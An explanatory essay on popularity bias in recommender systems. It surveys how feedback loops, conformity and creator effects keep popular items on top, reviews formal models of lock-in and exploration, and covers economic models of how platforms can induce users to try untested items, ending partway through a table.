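# Serendipity and the case for recommending less popular content

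## How popular items stay popular in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video, songs in an automatic playlist or products on a shop's front page. These services hold far more than anyone could look through. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites upload rates of more than 500 hours of video a minute for YouTube and one track every 1.4 seconds for Spotify. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that recommendations account for most of what people consume on such platforms, so these systems also determine which creators get an audience.

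Recommender systems learn mostly from users' reactions to items already shown to them, so an item with an audience keeps producing the data that gets it recommended, while a good item without an audience produces no such data. Some researchers and platform engineers conclude that the systems should deliberately show more content from less popular creators. Their case depends on a gap between popularity and quality. Popularity is the number of times users have chosen, watched or liked an item so far. Quality is the chance that a user values the item when it appears without any sign of its popularity, and it can differ from user to user.

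### From catalogue to screen

Most large recommender systems narrow their catalogue, the set of all items they could recommend, in stages because running an accurate model over billions of items for every visit would take too long. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe these stages for one of the largest short-video platforms in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. Several retrieval systems first select candidates from the catalogue. A ranking model then scores and orders the few hundred that remain, and a final stage arranges them for variety and business goals.

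The social network X has published much of its code, which gives a more detailed view. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the 2025 release. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the viewer follows and partly from about 35 other sources. It removes posts that are older than 48 hours or that the viewer has already seen. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, one for each kind of reaction (such as a like, reply or repost), and the post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities. X did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell which reactions the system rewards.

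The system adjusts some scores after calculating them. With the default values in the code, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and a reply from such an account keeps about 56%. X may use other values in production, but if they are similar, the discount most affects people with few followers, because nearly all of their potential audience is people who don't follow them. The 48-hour limit also means that a post that isn't recommended at first has little time to be recommended later.

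Newer designs merge the stages. A generative recommender is a language model that writes out a short code for the item a user is likely to want next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that most of these models are still one of several nomination sources and pass between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model at Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers that followed them. Although these designs differ a good deal from earlier ones, their training data come from the same source.

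### What the system records

A showing is one display of one item to one user (the trade says "impression"). For each showing the service logs what followed: a click, the seconds of viewing time, a purchase, or nothing. Engineers then fit a model to these logs that estimates how much user *u* will value item *i*. In the classic version, each user and each item gets a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and the score is the product of the two lists:

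s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

The numbers in q_i come from past reactions to item *i*, so the model can't compute them for a new item that has none. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. It affects fresh items, which are newly published, and tail items, which have collected few reactions. One partial remedy is to compute q_i from features of the item, such as its topic or language, so that it can be estimated from similar items with more history. New users also lack a history. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that the common solution is to show them whatever is popular, which adds more reactions to items that already had plenty.

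Users cannot react to items they never saw. *PIE* (2023), written by engineers at Facebook Watch, warns that the labels in the training data come mainly from items the system had recommended earlier. A missing reaction can therefore mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it, and the log does not show which.

Thin data makes estimates unreliable, but the errors don't always favour popular items. The generative models that Chen and colleagues studied learn from one logged "next item" per user, and a common training step treats every other suggestion as wrong. On a dataset of office products, this step cut the share of users whose true next item appeared among the model's top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%. Plausible items that the model had been suggesting to many people fell in the rankings, and rarely suggested items moved above them. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues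 (2026) found that the ranker at the shopping platform Taobao overestimated clicks by 14.7% in categories a user had not seen recently, compared with 4.2% elsewhere.

### The feedback loop and its three sources

In a feedback loop, the items a system shows influence what people choose, and those choices influence what the system shows next. For example, a song by a known band and one by a newcomer might be of equal quality, and 10% of listeners would like each.

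1. The band's followers play its song on the first day. The newcomer's song gets almost no plays.
2. The system trains on that day's log. It now has a firm estimate for the band's song and a vague one for the other.
3. It nominates the band's song for thousands of listeners and places it near the top of their lists, where people look first.
4. Ten thousand showings bring the band about 1,000 likes. Twenty showings bring the newcomer about two.
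5. Those reactions enter the log, engineers retrain the model on it, and the next round starts from a wider gap.

Both songs have a like rate of 10%. A ranker that used only like rates, and had enough showings to measure them, would treat the songs the same. But the songs differ in how often they become candidates for ranking and in how much evidence supports their scores.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues separate the "natural" skew in popularity, which exists because some songs appeal to more people or some products are cheaper, from the skew that the recommender adds. A skewed outcome alone therefore does not show that anything went wrong. From here on, popularity bias means a tendency to show or choose popular items more often than their quality warrants. Popularity lock-in is the extreme case, in which early popularity keeps an item on top and the system does not show users better items.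 Researchers can use formal models to work out when lock-in happens, but its causes are easier to understand one at a time.

The ranker can help keep popular items popular. It has more data on them, and it may also use popularity as an input. X's ranking model, for instance, receives a reputation score that X computes from who follows whom, though the published code does not show how much the score affects the ranking. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model how a majority that generates most of the data pulls the recommender towards its own taste, at the expense of users with niche interests. More accurate prediction would not remove all of these effects. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a ranking concentrates attention at the top, so a tiny difference in score can become a large difference in audience even when every score is correct.

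Users also often choose things because other people have chosen them, either because they trust the crowd or because they want to share what friends are watching. Researchers call the resulting distortion in the data conformity bias. It can occur without a recommender, as in a bookshop with a bestseller table. When a platform displays play counts and like counts, its log mixes what people enjoy with what they think others enjoy, and a model trained on the log cannot easily separate the two.

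Popular items can also stay popular because of how attention affects their creators, which is the cause people most often forget. An audience brings money, feedback and a reason to carry on, so a creator who gets lucky early may end up better than an equally talented one who did not. Two studies offer some evidence for this. Su and colleagues reserved places for fresh and tail items in a live experiment, and creators in that group went on to make more items that found an audience. Wang and colleagues saw uploads keep rising over a month of similar treatment. Both studies measured output and reach, so it remains an inference that the creators' work got better. Attention can also have less welcome effects. Creators drift towards formats that get reactions, and *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists self-censorship and the departure of niche creators among the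 harms of popularity bias.

The remedy depends on which of the three mechanisms keeps an item popular. Changing what the system shows acts directly on the ranker, while conformity calls for a different change, such as hiding popularity counts. If creators have improved because of their audience, the popular item may now be better, and a fair comparison would then confirm a ranking that began by accident.

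### Twenty trial showings

Suppose a music service gives every new song 20 trial showings and drops any song that nobody likes. If a fraction *q* of listeners would like a song, and each listener reacts independently, the chance of dropping it after *n* showings is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a song that 8% of listeners would like, that is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. With 50 showings, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

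The service has no way to detect its mistake, because it collects no more data on the dropped song. Its log contains 20 showings and no likes, the same as it would for a song that everybody hates. Systems of this kind do gradually correct the opposite error. A weak song that only 2% of listeners would like passes the trial about a third of the time, but hundreds more showings then reveal how weak it is, and the service drops it.

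Each showing given to a new song takes the place of a song the service already has reason to think the listener would enjoy. One new track arrives every 1.4 seconds, or roughly 62,000 a day, so giving each one 20 showings takes about 1.2 million showings a day, and giving each one 50 takes about 3.1 million. The service has to choose between exploitation, which means showing the item with the best current estimate, and exploration, which means showing an item partly to learn how good it is. Niche songs make the choice harder. A song that 1% of listeners would like fails the 20-showing trial 82% of the time and needs about 300 showings to bring that risk under 5%.

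The choice of listeners matters as much as the number of showings. Suppose the people who would like the 8% song all belong to one fifth of the audience and make up 40% of that group. The service would then drop the song about once in 27,000 trials if all 20 showings went to that group, and every time if they all went to other listeners.

### What counts as serendipity

People who favour recommending less popular content often say that it will bring serendipity. A recommendation is serendipitous if the user both did not expect it and finds it valuable, so whether an item qualifies depends on the user. This follows an old definition by Herlocker and colleagues, which *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) repeats: "a surprisingly interesting item he might not have otherwise discovered".

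In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010) use the example of a viewer who loves action films to distinguish serendipity from novelty and diversity. An action film the viewer has never heard of is novel. A comedy among the action films makes the list more diverse. A documentary that the viewer would never have looked for, but watches and enjoys, is serendipitous. One can add a fourth example, an action film that hardly anyone has watched and that this viewer finds dull, which is merely unpopular.

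Obscurity is easily mistaken for surprise because popularity is easier to measure than surprise. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) note in *What Is Serendipity?* that researchers have sometimes scored unexpectedness as the inverse of popularity, which makes any obscure item surprising by definition. They interviewed 17 people about discoveries made through recommendations and concluded that a serendipitous find feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. These criteria do not include obscurity, and one participant's discovery was a song by Taylor Swift, one of the best-known performers. The participant came across it in a TikTok trend, remembered liking it years before, and went on to collect her records and travel to a concert. Popularity can still keep a recommendation from feeling like a discovery. Another participant enjoyed the film *Avatar* but did not count it as one, because the hype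 had made it impossible to miss.

### The argument in five claims

Set out in full, the argument for favouring less popular content runs as follows.

1. Popularity measures quality badly.
2. Recommender systems learn only about what they show.
3. Valuable items therefore stay unseen.
4. Deliberate exposure finds those items at an acceptable cost.
5. Platforms left alone do too little of it.

The claim about learning is the best supported, because it describes how engineers build the training data. The word "only" is a little strong, though, since a model that uses an item's features can make predictions about items it has never shown. The claim that popularity is a bad measure is much less settled. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that most assume a focus on popular items is harmful, while tests with real users are rare. They add that popular items are often good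 recommendations. A system's lack of data on unseen items also doesn't show that users are missing much of value, because nearly all of those items could be poor.

Whether exploration is worthwhile seems to depend heavily on which items are shown. When Fan and colleagues inserted randomly chosen items from categories a user had not seen lately, they measured no significant gain in discovery. When they inserted items from such categories that the ranker had scored highly but had no room to show, the number of newly discovered categories rose by 3.47%. Platforms already do some exploration on their own. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) reports that Facebook Reels sets aside a quota for cold-start videos. The dispute is over how much platforms explore, and there is reason to expect that they explore too little. An ordinary A/B test compares two randomly chosen groups of users who share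 the same catalogue. A song that exploration uncovers in one group soon reaches the other, so the benefit cancels out of the comparison while the losses from the extra showings remain.

The whole argument has a strong and a weak form. The strong form says that recommender systems must favour less popular content as a general rule, which is true only if all five claims hold across very different services. The weak form says that some extra exposure, for some items on some platforms, does more good than harm. This can be true even if the claim about popularity is false, because a measure that is right on average can still be wrong about many songs. The weak form does not depend on the claim about platforms either. If a service already explores the right amount, the weak form is still true, but the service has nothing left to change.

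"Less popular" is also ambiguous. It can describe a song with 50,000 showings and a handful of likes or a song with 20 showings and no likes. The trial example gives a reason to keep showing the second song, but not the first.

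## Mathematical models of ranking by popularity

New web pages have the same difficulty as new songs. In the early 2000s, most search engines ranked results by some measure of popularity, such as the number of links to a page, and people discovered new pages mainly by searching. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that search engines should put unvisited pages at random places in the results. Other researchers have since built more general models of ranking by popularity, from which one can work out when such a ranking brings good items to the top and when it keeps them down.

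### Random places for unseen pages

Pandey and colleagues model a single topic with a fixed number of pages and users. Each page has a quality Q, which is how much an average user would like it after seeing it. Its awareness A is the share of users who have visited it at least once. Its popularity is the product of the two:

P = A × Q

A page's popularity is zero before anybody has visited it, however good it is, and equals its quality once everybody has. Popularity is therefore a misleading measure of quality for a search engine only while awareness of the page is low.

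The engine sorts pages by P, and users click mostly near the top. Pandey and colleagues used logs from the search engine AltaVista to set visits in proportion to rank to the power −3/2, so the second result gets about 35% as many visits as the first. In the standard scenario, the topic has 10,000 pages and 1,000 visits a day, and a page lasts a year and a half on average before an unknown page of equal quality replaces it. A page at rank 5,000 then gets one visit about every two and a half years, so a new page that starts there will probably be replaced before anyone sees it.

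To help such pages, the engine collects them in a pool and shuffles it. It then fills the results from the top, at each position taking the next page from the pool with probability *r* and otherwise the next most popular page. The engine can also protect the first result or the first few from any change. Pandey and colleagues compared two ways of filling the pool. One gave every page the same chance of entering it, and the other admitted only pages with zero awareness. Admitting only unseen pages worked better, since good pages became popular sooner and users visited higher-quality pages in the long run.

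They measure long-run quality as quality-per-click, the average quality of all the pages that users visit over a long period:

QPC = Σ (visits × quality) / Σ visits

This measure includes both the harm and the benefit of exploration. A click on a poor new page lowers the average immediately, while discovering a good page raises it for as long as the page exists.

Pandey and colleagues recommend setting *r* to 0.1, starting at the first or second position, and promoting only unseen pages. About one result in ten is then an unseen page. Starting at the second position keeps the top result in place for searches with one obvious answer, such as the name of a university. In the standard scenario, promotion from the first position gives the pool about 100 of the 1,000 daily visits. Even if half of all pages were in the pool, each would get a visit about every 50 days.

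In their simulations, this scheme raised quality-per-click substantially for most kinds of topic. The gain was larger when pages lasted longer, because fewer new pages competed for the promoted places. The gain disappeared when the average page had about 1,000 visits a day, because users found the good pages without the promotion.

They also ran a live test on a website with several thousand jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, the software randomly assigned each of 962 volunteers to one of two versions. One version ranked jokes strictly by popularity, and the other inserted new jokes just below position 20. The share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60% higher in the version with new jokes. The result supports promoting new items, but it provides little evidence for or against the 10% recommendation because the test inserted new jokes at a fixed place outside the top 20 rather than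 at random places starting from the top.

### Varied searches soften the effect

Pandey and colleagues assume that every search on a topic returns the same list. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues argue that real searches are too varied for this assumption to hold. They first calculated that if everybody saw one list of the whole web, traffic to a page would be proportional to the number of links to it raised to the power of about 1.8. A page with ten times as many links would then get about 63 times the traffic, compared with ten times if people only followed links at random.

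They then collected traffic and link counts for 28,164 websites. Traffic rose less than in proportion to links, which fitted neither prediction. They attributed this to specific queries, which return only a small part of the web. A page that is obscure overall can come first among the few pages about a rare subject. Their simulation of 4.5 million queries with realistic numbers of results reproduced the traffic data.

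This is good evidence that popular pages did not crowd out the rest of the web as badly as researchers had feared. It is weaker evidence about any single list, where a new page on a narrow subject still competes with the established page on that subject. Traffic and link counts do not measure quality, so they cannot show whether people reached the best pages.

### Popularity bias and exploration cost

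People who choose popular items may be using other people's judgement, so some reliance on popularity could improve their choices. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, built a model to find out how much. The model has a fixed set of *N* items, each with a quality q between 0 and 1. All items start equally popular, and a user selects one item at each step.

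With probability β, the user selects by popularity. The chance of selecting item *i* then depends on its popularity rank rᵢ:

P_pop(i) = rᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(−α)

With probability 1 − β, the user selects by quality:

P_qual(i) = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

The selected item's count rises by one, which may change the ranking for the next user. The parameter β is the popularity bias, and α is the exploration cost, which describes how reluctant users are to look far down the list. When α is 0, they pick from the whole list at random, and when α is large, they consider only the top few items.

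If β is 0, users select items in proportion to quality, so the average quality of selected items is ∫q²dq / ∫q dq = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. This is well below 1 because these users are more likely to pick a better item but not certain to. If β is 1, selection doesn't depend on quality and chance determines which items become popular, so the average over many runs is 1/2.

For the values in between, Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated 1,000 items and 10⁸ selections, with 100 runs for each setting. The table gives the best popularity bias they found in each regime and the share of popularity-driven choices that go to the highest-ranked items, which follows from the first formula.

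| Exploration cost α | Share going to the top item | Share going to the top ten | Popularity bias β with the highest average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8% | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | about 0.3 |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 0 |

When α is low, choosing by popularity is nearly random. At α = 0 the average quality is exactly (1 − β) × 2/3 + β × 1/2, which falls steadily as β rises, so users who are willing to look through everything do better by judging for themselves.

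When α is high, nearly all popularity-driven choices go to a few items that happened to be chosen early. The ranking settles before quality-driven choices can sort the items, and later users keep choosing the same few.

Near α = 1, popularity-driven choices favour the top-ranked items but still reach many others. Quality-driven choices keep improving the order, which benefits the users who follow popularity. The average rises above 2/3 when β is near 0.3, but when β is much higher, too few users judge for themselves and early luck again has a large effect.

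Ciampaglia and colleagues also measured how closely the final popularity ranking matched the quality ranking. Any popularity bias made the match worse, though only slightly until β became large. The best setting therefore improves the average choice but still ranks some good items too low.

They suggest that a platform could estimate α from how quickly engagement falls with position and then tune β accordingly. But popularity helps only within a narrow range. For the AltaVista logs, Pandey and colleagues used an exponent of 1.5 and Fortunato and colleagues measured 1.63. Both are above the value at which popularity helped most.

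### Why early leaders stay on top

An early ranking can become permanent under quite general conditions. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) proved in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* that if a higher rank brings an item more new selections, the ranking eventually stops changing. The final order can depend on chance.

One of their examples leads to a simple condition for lock-in. Suppose each item has an appeal *a*, and its position adds a bonus, λ₁ for first place and λ₂ for second. The chance that an item gets the next selection is proportional to the sum of its appeal and its bonus. A worse item W can then stay above a better item B for good if

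a_W + λ₁ > a_B + λ₂

Lock-in is possible when the first-place bonus exceeds the second-place bonus by more than the difference in appeal. If W has an appeal of 4, B has an appeal of 5, and the bonuses are 3 for first place and 1 for second, then W and B are selected at a ratio of 7 to 6 whenever W is on top. If the first-place bonus were only 1.5, the ratio would be 5.5 to 6 and B would overtake W.

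A few random showings do not break this kind of lock-in if the system keeps ranking by total selections, because W still gains faster than B. The platform has to weaken the bonus, add a lot of exploration, or rank by something else, such as likes per showing. Pandey and colleagues needed little randomness because their measure of popularity, unlike a count of every play, has a ceiling. Their measure depends on how many people know a page and how much they like it, so repeat visits add nothing. Once everyone knows two pages, the better one ranks higher.

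Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, work out what lock-in costs users. In their model a user sees a short ranked list and selects one item or none. Each item has a score dᵢ, which is the sum of its quality for that user, the effect of its popularity and the effect of its position. The user selects item *i* with probability

exp(dᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(dⱼ))

where the 1 stands for selecting nothing. The system sees the selections but not the quality. Tennenholtz and colleagues judge a ranker by its regret, which is the user value lost over time compared with the best possible ranking.

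They first consider a ranker that puts the most-selected items on top. To see why an early lead lasts, they analyse two items when users care only about position. Suppose two out of three selections go to whichever item is on top. If one item leads by a single selection, the chance that the other ever catches up is one half, by the gambler's ruin formula, and the chance that it ever overtakes is one quarter. A lead of one selection therefore becomes permanent three times out of four, even though neither item is better.

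When the permanent leader is the worse item, every later user loses the same amount on average. A loss of 0.02 per visit adds up to 200 after 10,000 visits and 20,000 after a million. The loss is small in lucky runs where the best item takes the lead, but the ranker's regret, averaged over all runs, still grows in proportion to time. More data do not help, because each new selection reinforces the existing order.

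### When clicks cannot reveal quality

A better ranker would try to estimate quality from the selections. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their proof compares two situations that look the same in the data.

Suppose a service shows one song at a time. In the first situation, song A scores 0.2 for quality and its popularity eventually adds 0.8, while song B scores −0.2 and its popularity eventually adds 1.2. In the second situation, the songs' values are swapped. Every total is 1, so about 73% of users select whichever song they see in either situation. Once the effect of popularity has levelled off, users' selections therefore don't show which song is better.

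The selections from before that point contain some information, but their number is limited, and the rate at which the effect of popularity grew is unknown to the service. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that for any ranking algorithm there is some problem of this kind in which regret grows at least in proportion to time. Neither more clicks of the same kind nor more exploration would help.

Quality can be recovered if the traits that determine how much a user likes an item vary at least partly independently of the traits that determine how strongly popularity sways that user. For example, two groups of listeners might have the same tastes, but only one might pay attention to play counts. Any difference in their choices would then show the effect of the counts. A platform could probably create such variation by hiding the counts from randomly chosen users, much as the Music Lab experiment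 hid download counts from some of its listeners.

Under this condition, Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates quality and the effect of popularity together. Like other bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options, it adds a bonus to lists whose value is uncertain. Its total loss, or regret, grows roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so a hundred times as many visits reduces the average loss per visit to about a tenth. The guarantee gets weaker as taste and susceptibility to popularity become harder to separate.

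The guarantee is of limited use for new items. It includes a fixed loss that is larger when there are more items, because the algorithm learns only from lists on which every item has been selected often enough for its popularity effect to level off. A large music service could not get most of its new tracks selected that often. A simpler method may work better for new items, because they have little popularity to distort people's reactions. The first reactions may therefore be the least distorted evidence of quality that the service will get.

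### Users who compare several items

In the model of Ciampaglia and colleagues, a user who follows popularity does not judge quality. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume instead that every user looks at *K* items and picks the best. Popularity affects only which items the user looks at, through the same formula with the exponent α. They ask how large *K* must be to guarantee that the popularity ranking eventually matches the quality ranking.

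If users look at random items (α = 0), comparing two is enough to get the order right, because a better item wins more of its comparisons. The average quality of what they choose is fairly low, though, since both items may be poor. With mild popularity bias (α above 0 and up to 1), the number of items users must compare grows without limit as the catalogue grows. With stronger bias (α above 1), it stays bounded and is usually small. In Gaeta and colleagues' example of a video service with 100 films in a genre, users would have to compare at least nine films at α = 0.5 to guarantee the right order.

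Mild bias does harm because users seldom compare the best items with each other. Suppose the second-best film, M, ranks first and the best film, H, ranks second. Users who compare two films choose H if they see both M and H. But with 100 films and α = 0.5, most users who see M compare it with a weaker film and choose M. M then collects about 10% of all selections and H only about 7.5%, so M stays ahead. With α = 0, users would see M and H equally often, and the few direct comparisons would put H ahead. With a very high α, most users see both films and choose H.

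These results seem to contradict those of Ciampaglia and colleagues, who found that popularity helped near α = 1 and did harm when α was high. The results differ mainly because of what users do at the top of the list. A ranking that concentrates attention gives the best items more chances to beat each other if users compare the leading items, but it keeps early leaders on top if users take the leading item without comparing.

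The two papers also use different standards. Ciampaglia and colleagues measure the average quality of choices, while Gaeta and colleagues require a perfect order, which is much stricter. In one of Gaeta and colleagues' cases, with ten items, two comparisons per user and α = 1, the ranking could settle into any of four orders, which differed only in how they ranked the top three items. Users lose little if those three are about equally good.

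The wrong film can stay on top if more than about 0.7% of users always choose the most popular one, even when everyone else compares nine films drawn at random from 100. In the popularity-biased version of the model, once half of all users always choose the most popular film, no amount of comparison by the others guarantees the right order. Even when strong popularity bias produces the right order, the best item gets nearly all the selections and good items just below it get few.

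### When the catalogue changes

All of these models except the one by Pandey and colleagues use a fixed catalogue and mostly describe the ranking after it has settled, which can take a very long time. The simulations by Ciampaglia and colleagues averaged 100,000 selections per item. In one simulation by Gaeta and colleagues, ten items needed about a million selections before their shares settled. On a service with constant uploads, most items would be old or gone by then.

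*The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (Zhang, Medo and colleagues, 2018) applies the two selection formulas of Ciampaglia and colleagues to a growing catalogue. Items arrive one at a time until there are 10,000, and each new item links to six older ones, as a scientific paper cites earlier papers. Older items have had longer to collect links, so a ranking by total links favours them regardless of quality.

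Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each item's count with the counts of items of similar age. With α = 1 and β = 0.7, the correlation between an item's quality and its final popularity was 0.12 when the ranking used total counts and 0.35 when it used corrected counts. The correction improved the correlation at every setting in which ranking mattered. Letting old items drop out made little difference.

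They also found that under the ordinary popularity ranking the correlation fell fairly steadily as α rose, which had not happened with a fixed catalogue. Relying on a few top items is clearly still a danger in a growing catalogue, but they did not measure the average quality of choices, so it is unclear whether moderate popularity bias near α = 1 is still beneficial.

Results from Zhang and colleagues weaken the case for random promotion. They filled half of the top ten places with randomly chosen items. When users relied heavily on the ranking, this made little difference to quality if α was below 1 and lowered it if α was above 1, although it spread popularity more evenly. Pandey and colleagues had found a clear benefit, but they promoted far fewer items and chose only unseen ones. A random draw from the whole catalogue often picks an item that has already had a fair chance. The two models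 also differ in other ways, including the ranking each used for comparison, so we can't be sure that the number and choice of promoted items explain the different results. Still, both sets of results favour giving the extra showings to items about which little is known rather than to unpopular items in general.

### When tastes differ and lists are personal

Models that give each item a single quality can define a right order for everyone. When tastes differ, a popularity ranking can be accurate and still serve many people badly. Suppose 60% of listeners love one song and dislike another, and the other 40% feel the opposite. A ranking with perfect data would put the majority's song first for everyone. The minority need a different list. More exploration would not help them, because the system already knows how popular each song would be.

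Gaeta and colleagues tried a version of their model with ten items and up to three groups of users, each with its own random order of preference. With two groups, the ranking could settle in several orders even when users compared many items, unless they looked at items at random. The average quality of choices, as each group judged it, tended to fall as the number of groups grew. The number of comparisons that guaranteed the right order in the simpler model no longer gave any guarantee.

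Quality can also change over time, since an audience may help a creator improve. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that if improvement speeds up as the audience grows, favouring early leaders could raise the value users get in the long run. Favouring them could also lower that value if creators with small audiences give up. The models of lock-in treat a worse item on top as a permanent loss, but the loss may not be permanent if the item's creator is improving.

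Personalised lists, like varied searches, should reduce lock-in across a platform because an item that is unpopular overall can still rank high for the people it suits. The simulations by Pandey and colleagues support this, since strict popularity ranking performed worse on longer lists even when the number of visits per page stayed the same. But if a personalised system learns what jazz listeners like only from other jazz listeners, it collects fewer useful reactions to each song, and popularity ranking works badly when visits are few. Researchers can test how these effects balance with simulations that retrain a personalised recommender on users' choices, such as those in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026).

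The model of Tennenholtz and colleagues already allows each user to value items differently, so its result that clicks sometimes cannot reveal quality also applies to personalised recommendations. Differences between users help only if they separate taste from susceptibility to popularity. If the people who like a genre most are also the most influenced by its charts, the system still cannot tell the two effects apart.

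### When people want what others have

All the calculations so far treat following the crowd as a way to find good items or as a mistake. But people sometimes enjoy an item more because others know it too. They can discuss a series with friends or sing along at a concert. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow for this by defining an item's value to a user as its quality plus some multiple of its popularity. A ranker that doesn't distinguish quality from popularity may then do reasonably well, because some of the clicks that popularity attracts reflect real enjoyment. It still falls short of the best ranking, which requires knowing how much each contributes to that value.

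Shared enjoyment reduces the harm of popularity ranking for each user, but it can also strengthen lock-in. Suppose a popular series has a quality of 0.5, an unknown one has a quality of 0.6, and people get an extra 0.2 from watching what everyone else watches. A single viewer gets 0.7 from the popular series and 0.6 from the unknown one, so the popular series is the right recommendation for that viewer. If everyone switched, each would get 0.8, but a system that optimizes recommendations one viewer at a time would never find this improvement. Exploration would also reduce viewers' enjoyment more than in the models without shared enjoyment, because a viewer who tries the unknown series loses the extra 0.2 even if the series is good.

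## Economic models of who pays for discovery

A viewer who tries an unknown series risks wasting an evening. If the series is good, most of the benefit goes to people who watch it later because of that first reaction. Economists call such information a public good because everyone can use it, so no single person has enough reason to produce it. They use models to study why anyone would agree to go first, while the models of ranking mostly deal with how a list steers people's choices.

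### A safe song and an unknown one

Suppose a listener can play either a familiar song worth 5 units of enjoyment or an unknown song that has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The unknown song is worth 3 on average, so a listener who cares only about the next few minutes plays the familiar one.

Suppose also that everybody learns how good the unknown song is once one person has played it. The first listener gives up 2 units on average by trying it. Each later listener then plays it if it turned out well and the familiar song otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 units on average, or 1.5 more than before. Two later listeners are enough to justify the trial, and a thousand would gain 1,500 units in total. But if listeners choose for themselves, nobody tries the unknown song, so nobody learns how good it is and there are no ratings to publish.

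The problem does not arise when every option teaches later users equally much, because then nobody has to give anything up for their sake. *A Robust Wisdom of the Crowd* (Fershtman, 2024) gives the conditions under which self-interested users who see past choices and results all make the socially best choice without intervention. The two songs do not meet these conditions, because playing the familiar song teaches later users nothing.

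### Withholding information so that users explore

A platform can change what users do by choosing what to tell them. This idea goes back to *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014), which models a service that has all past results and advises users as they arrive one at a time. Users choose between two options, each with a fixed but unknown value. If the service reveals nothing, everybody takes the option that looks better in advance, and even if it reveals everything, users explore too little.

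A navigation app can get drivers to test an untried route more often by giving them only partial information. Suppose route A takes 20 to 40 minutes and route B takes 10 to 60, with every time in each range equally likely, so A averages 30 minutes and B averages 35. The first driver takes A. If the app publishes that driver's time, the second driver tries B only if A took more than 35 minutes, which happens a quarter of the time. The app could instead recommend B whenever A took more than 30 minutes, without giving the time. A driver who gets this recommendation knows only that A took between 30 and 40 minutes, or 35 on average, and so has no reason to refuse, which means B gets tested half the time.

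Later drivers are easier to persuade, because "take B" may mean that an earlier driver found B faster. The app can therefore test B on a later driver even if A turned out fairly well. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of users who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. The method fails if A could never turn out worse than B's average, because every driver would then know that all earlier drivers had taken A and would not believe a recommendation of B. The navigation company Waze faces this problem. Kremer and colleagues report that its president admitted the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

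### Recommending untested films to some users

Kremer and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that one trial reveals an option's value. Reactions to films and songs are less conclusive and come in slowly. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, derive the policy that maximises the welfare of all users over time when a platform learns gradually.

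In the model, a good film is worth 1 to a user, a bad film is worth 0, and watching either has a cost, say 0.5. Users therefore want at least an even chance that a film is good. Suppose 40 of 100 new films are good, and the platform's own research identifies 10 of them before release. The platform cannot tell which of the remaining 90 films are the other 30 good ones.

A fully transparent platform recommends the 10 proven films and discloses that it knows nothing about the other 90. Only one in three of those is good, so nobody watches them and the platform never finds the 30 good ones. Recommending all 100 films to everyone would be worse, because only 40% of the recommendations would be good and users would ignore all of them.

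The best policy lies in between. The platform recommends the 10 proven films to everyone and each of the other 90 to a random third of users, without saying which are proven. Each user gets the 10 proven films and 30 untested ones, 10 of which are good. Half of these 40 recommendations are good, just enough for users to follow them.

Early users bear the loss from this exploration. Each gives up 15 units on the 30 untested films and gets back 10, a loss of 5, but gains 5 from the 10 proven films. Early users therefore break even, and the platform has used the whole benefit of its research on exploration. In this simple model, the chance that the platform recognises a good film equals the share of users who watched it, so it discovers 10 more good films. These are worth 5 units to each later user, so the policy produces a net benefit once later users outnumber early ones.

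### How the best policy changes over time

In the full model, users arrive continuously and good news about a good film can come at any moment, sooner if more people are watching. Let p₀ be the chance that the film is good at release, p the platform's current estimate if no good news has come, and c the cost of watching. If p₀ is below c, the largest share of users to whom the platform can credibly recommend an unproven film is

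α = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p))

The longer the platform goes without good news, the lower p falls. The table uses values from one of Che and Hörner's examples, in which half of all films are good and users want a two-in-three chance of a good one.

| Platform's estimate that the film is good | Largest share of users who can get the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 50% (at release) | 0% |
| 45% | 15% |
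| 40% | 25% |
| 35% | 31%, after which the platform stops |

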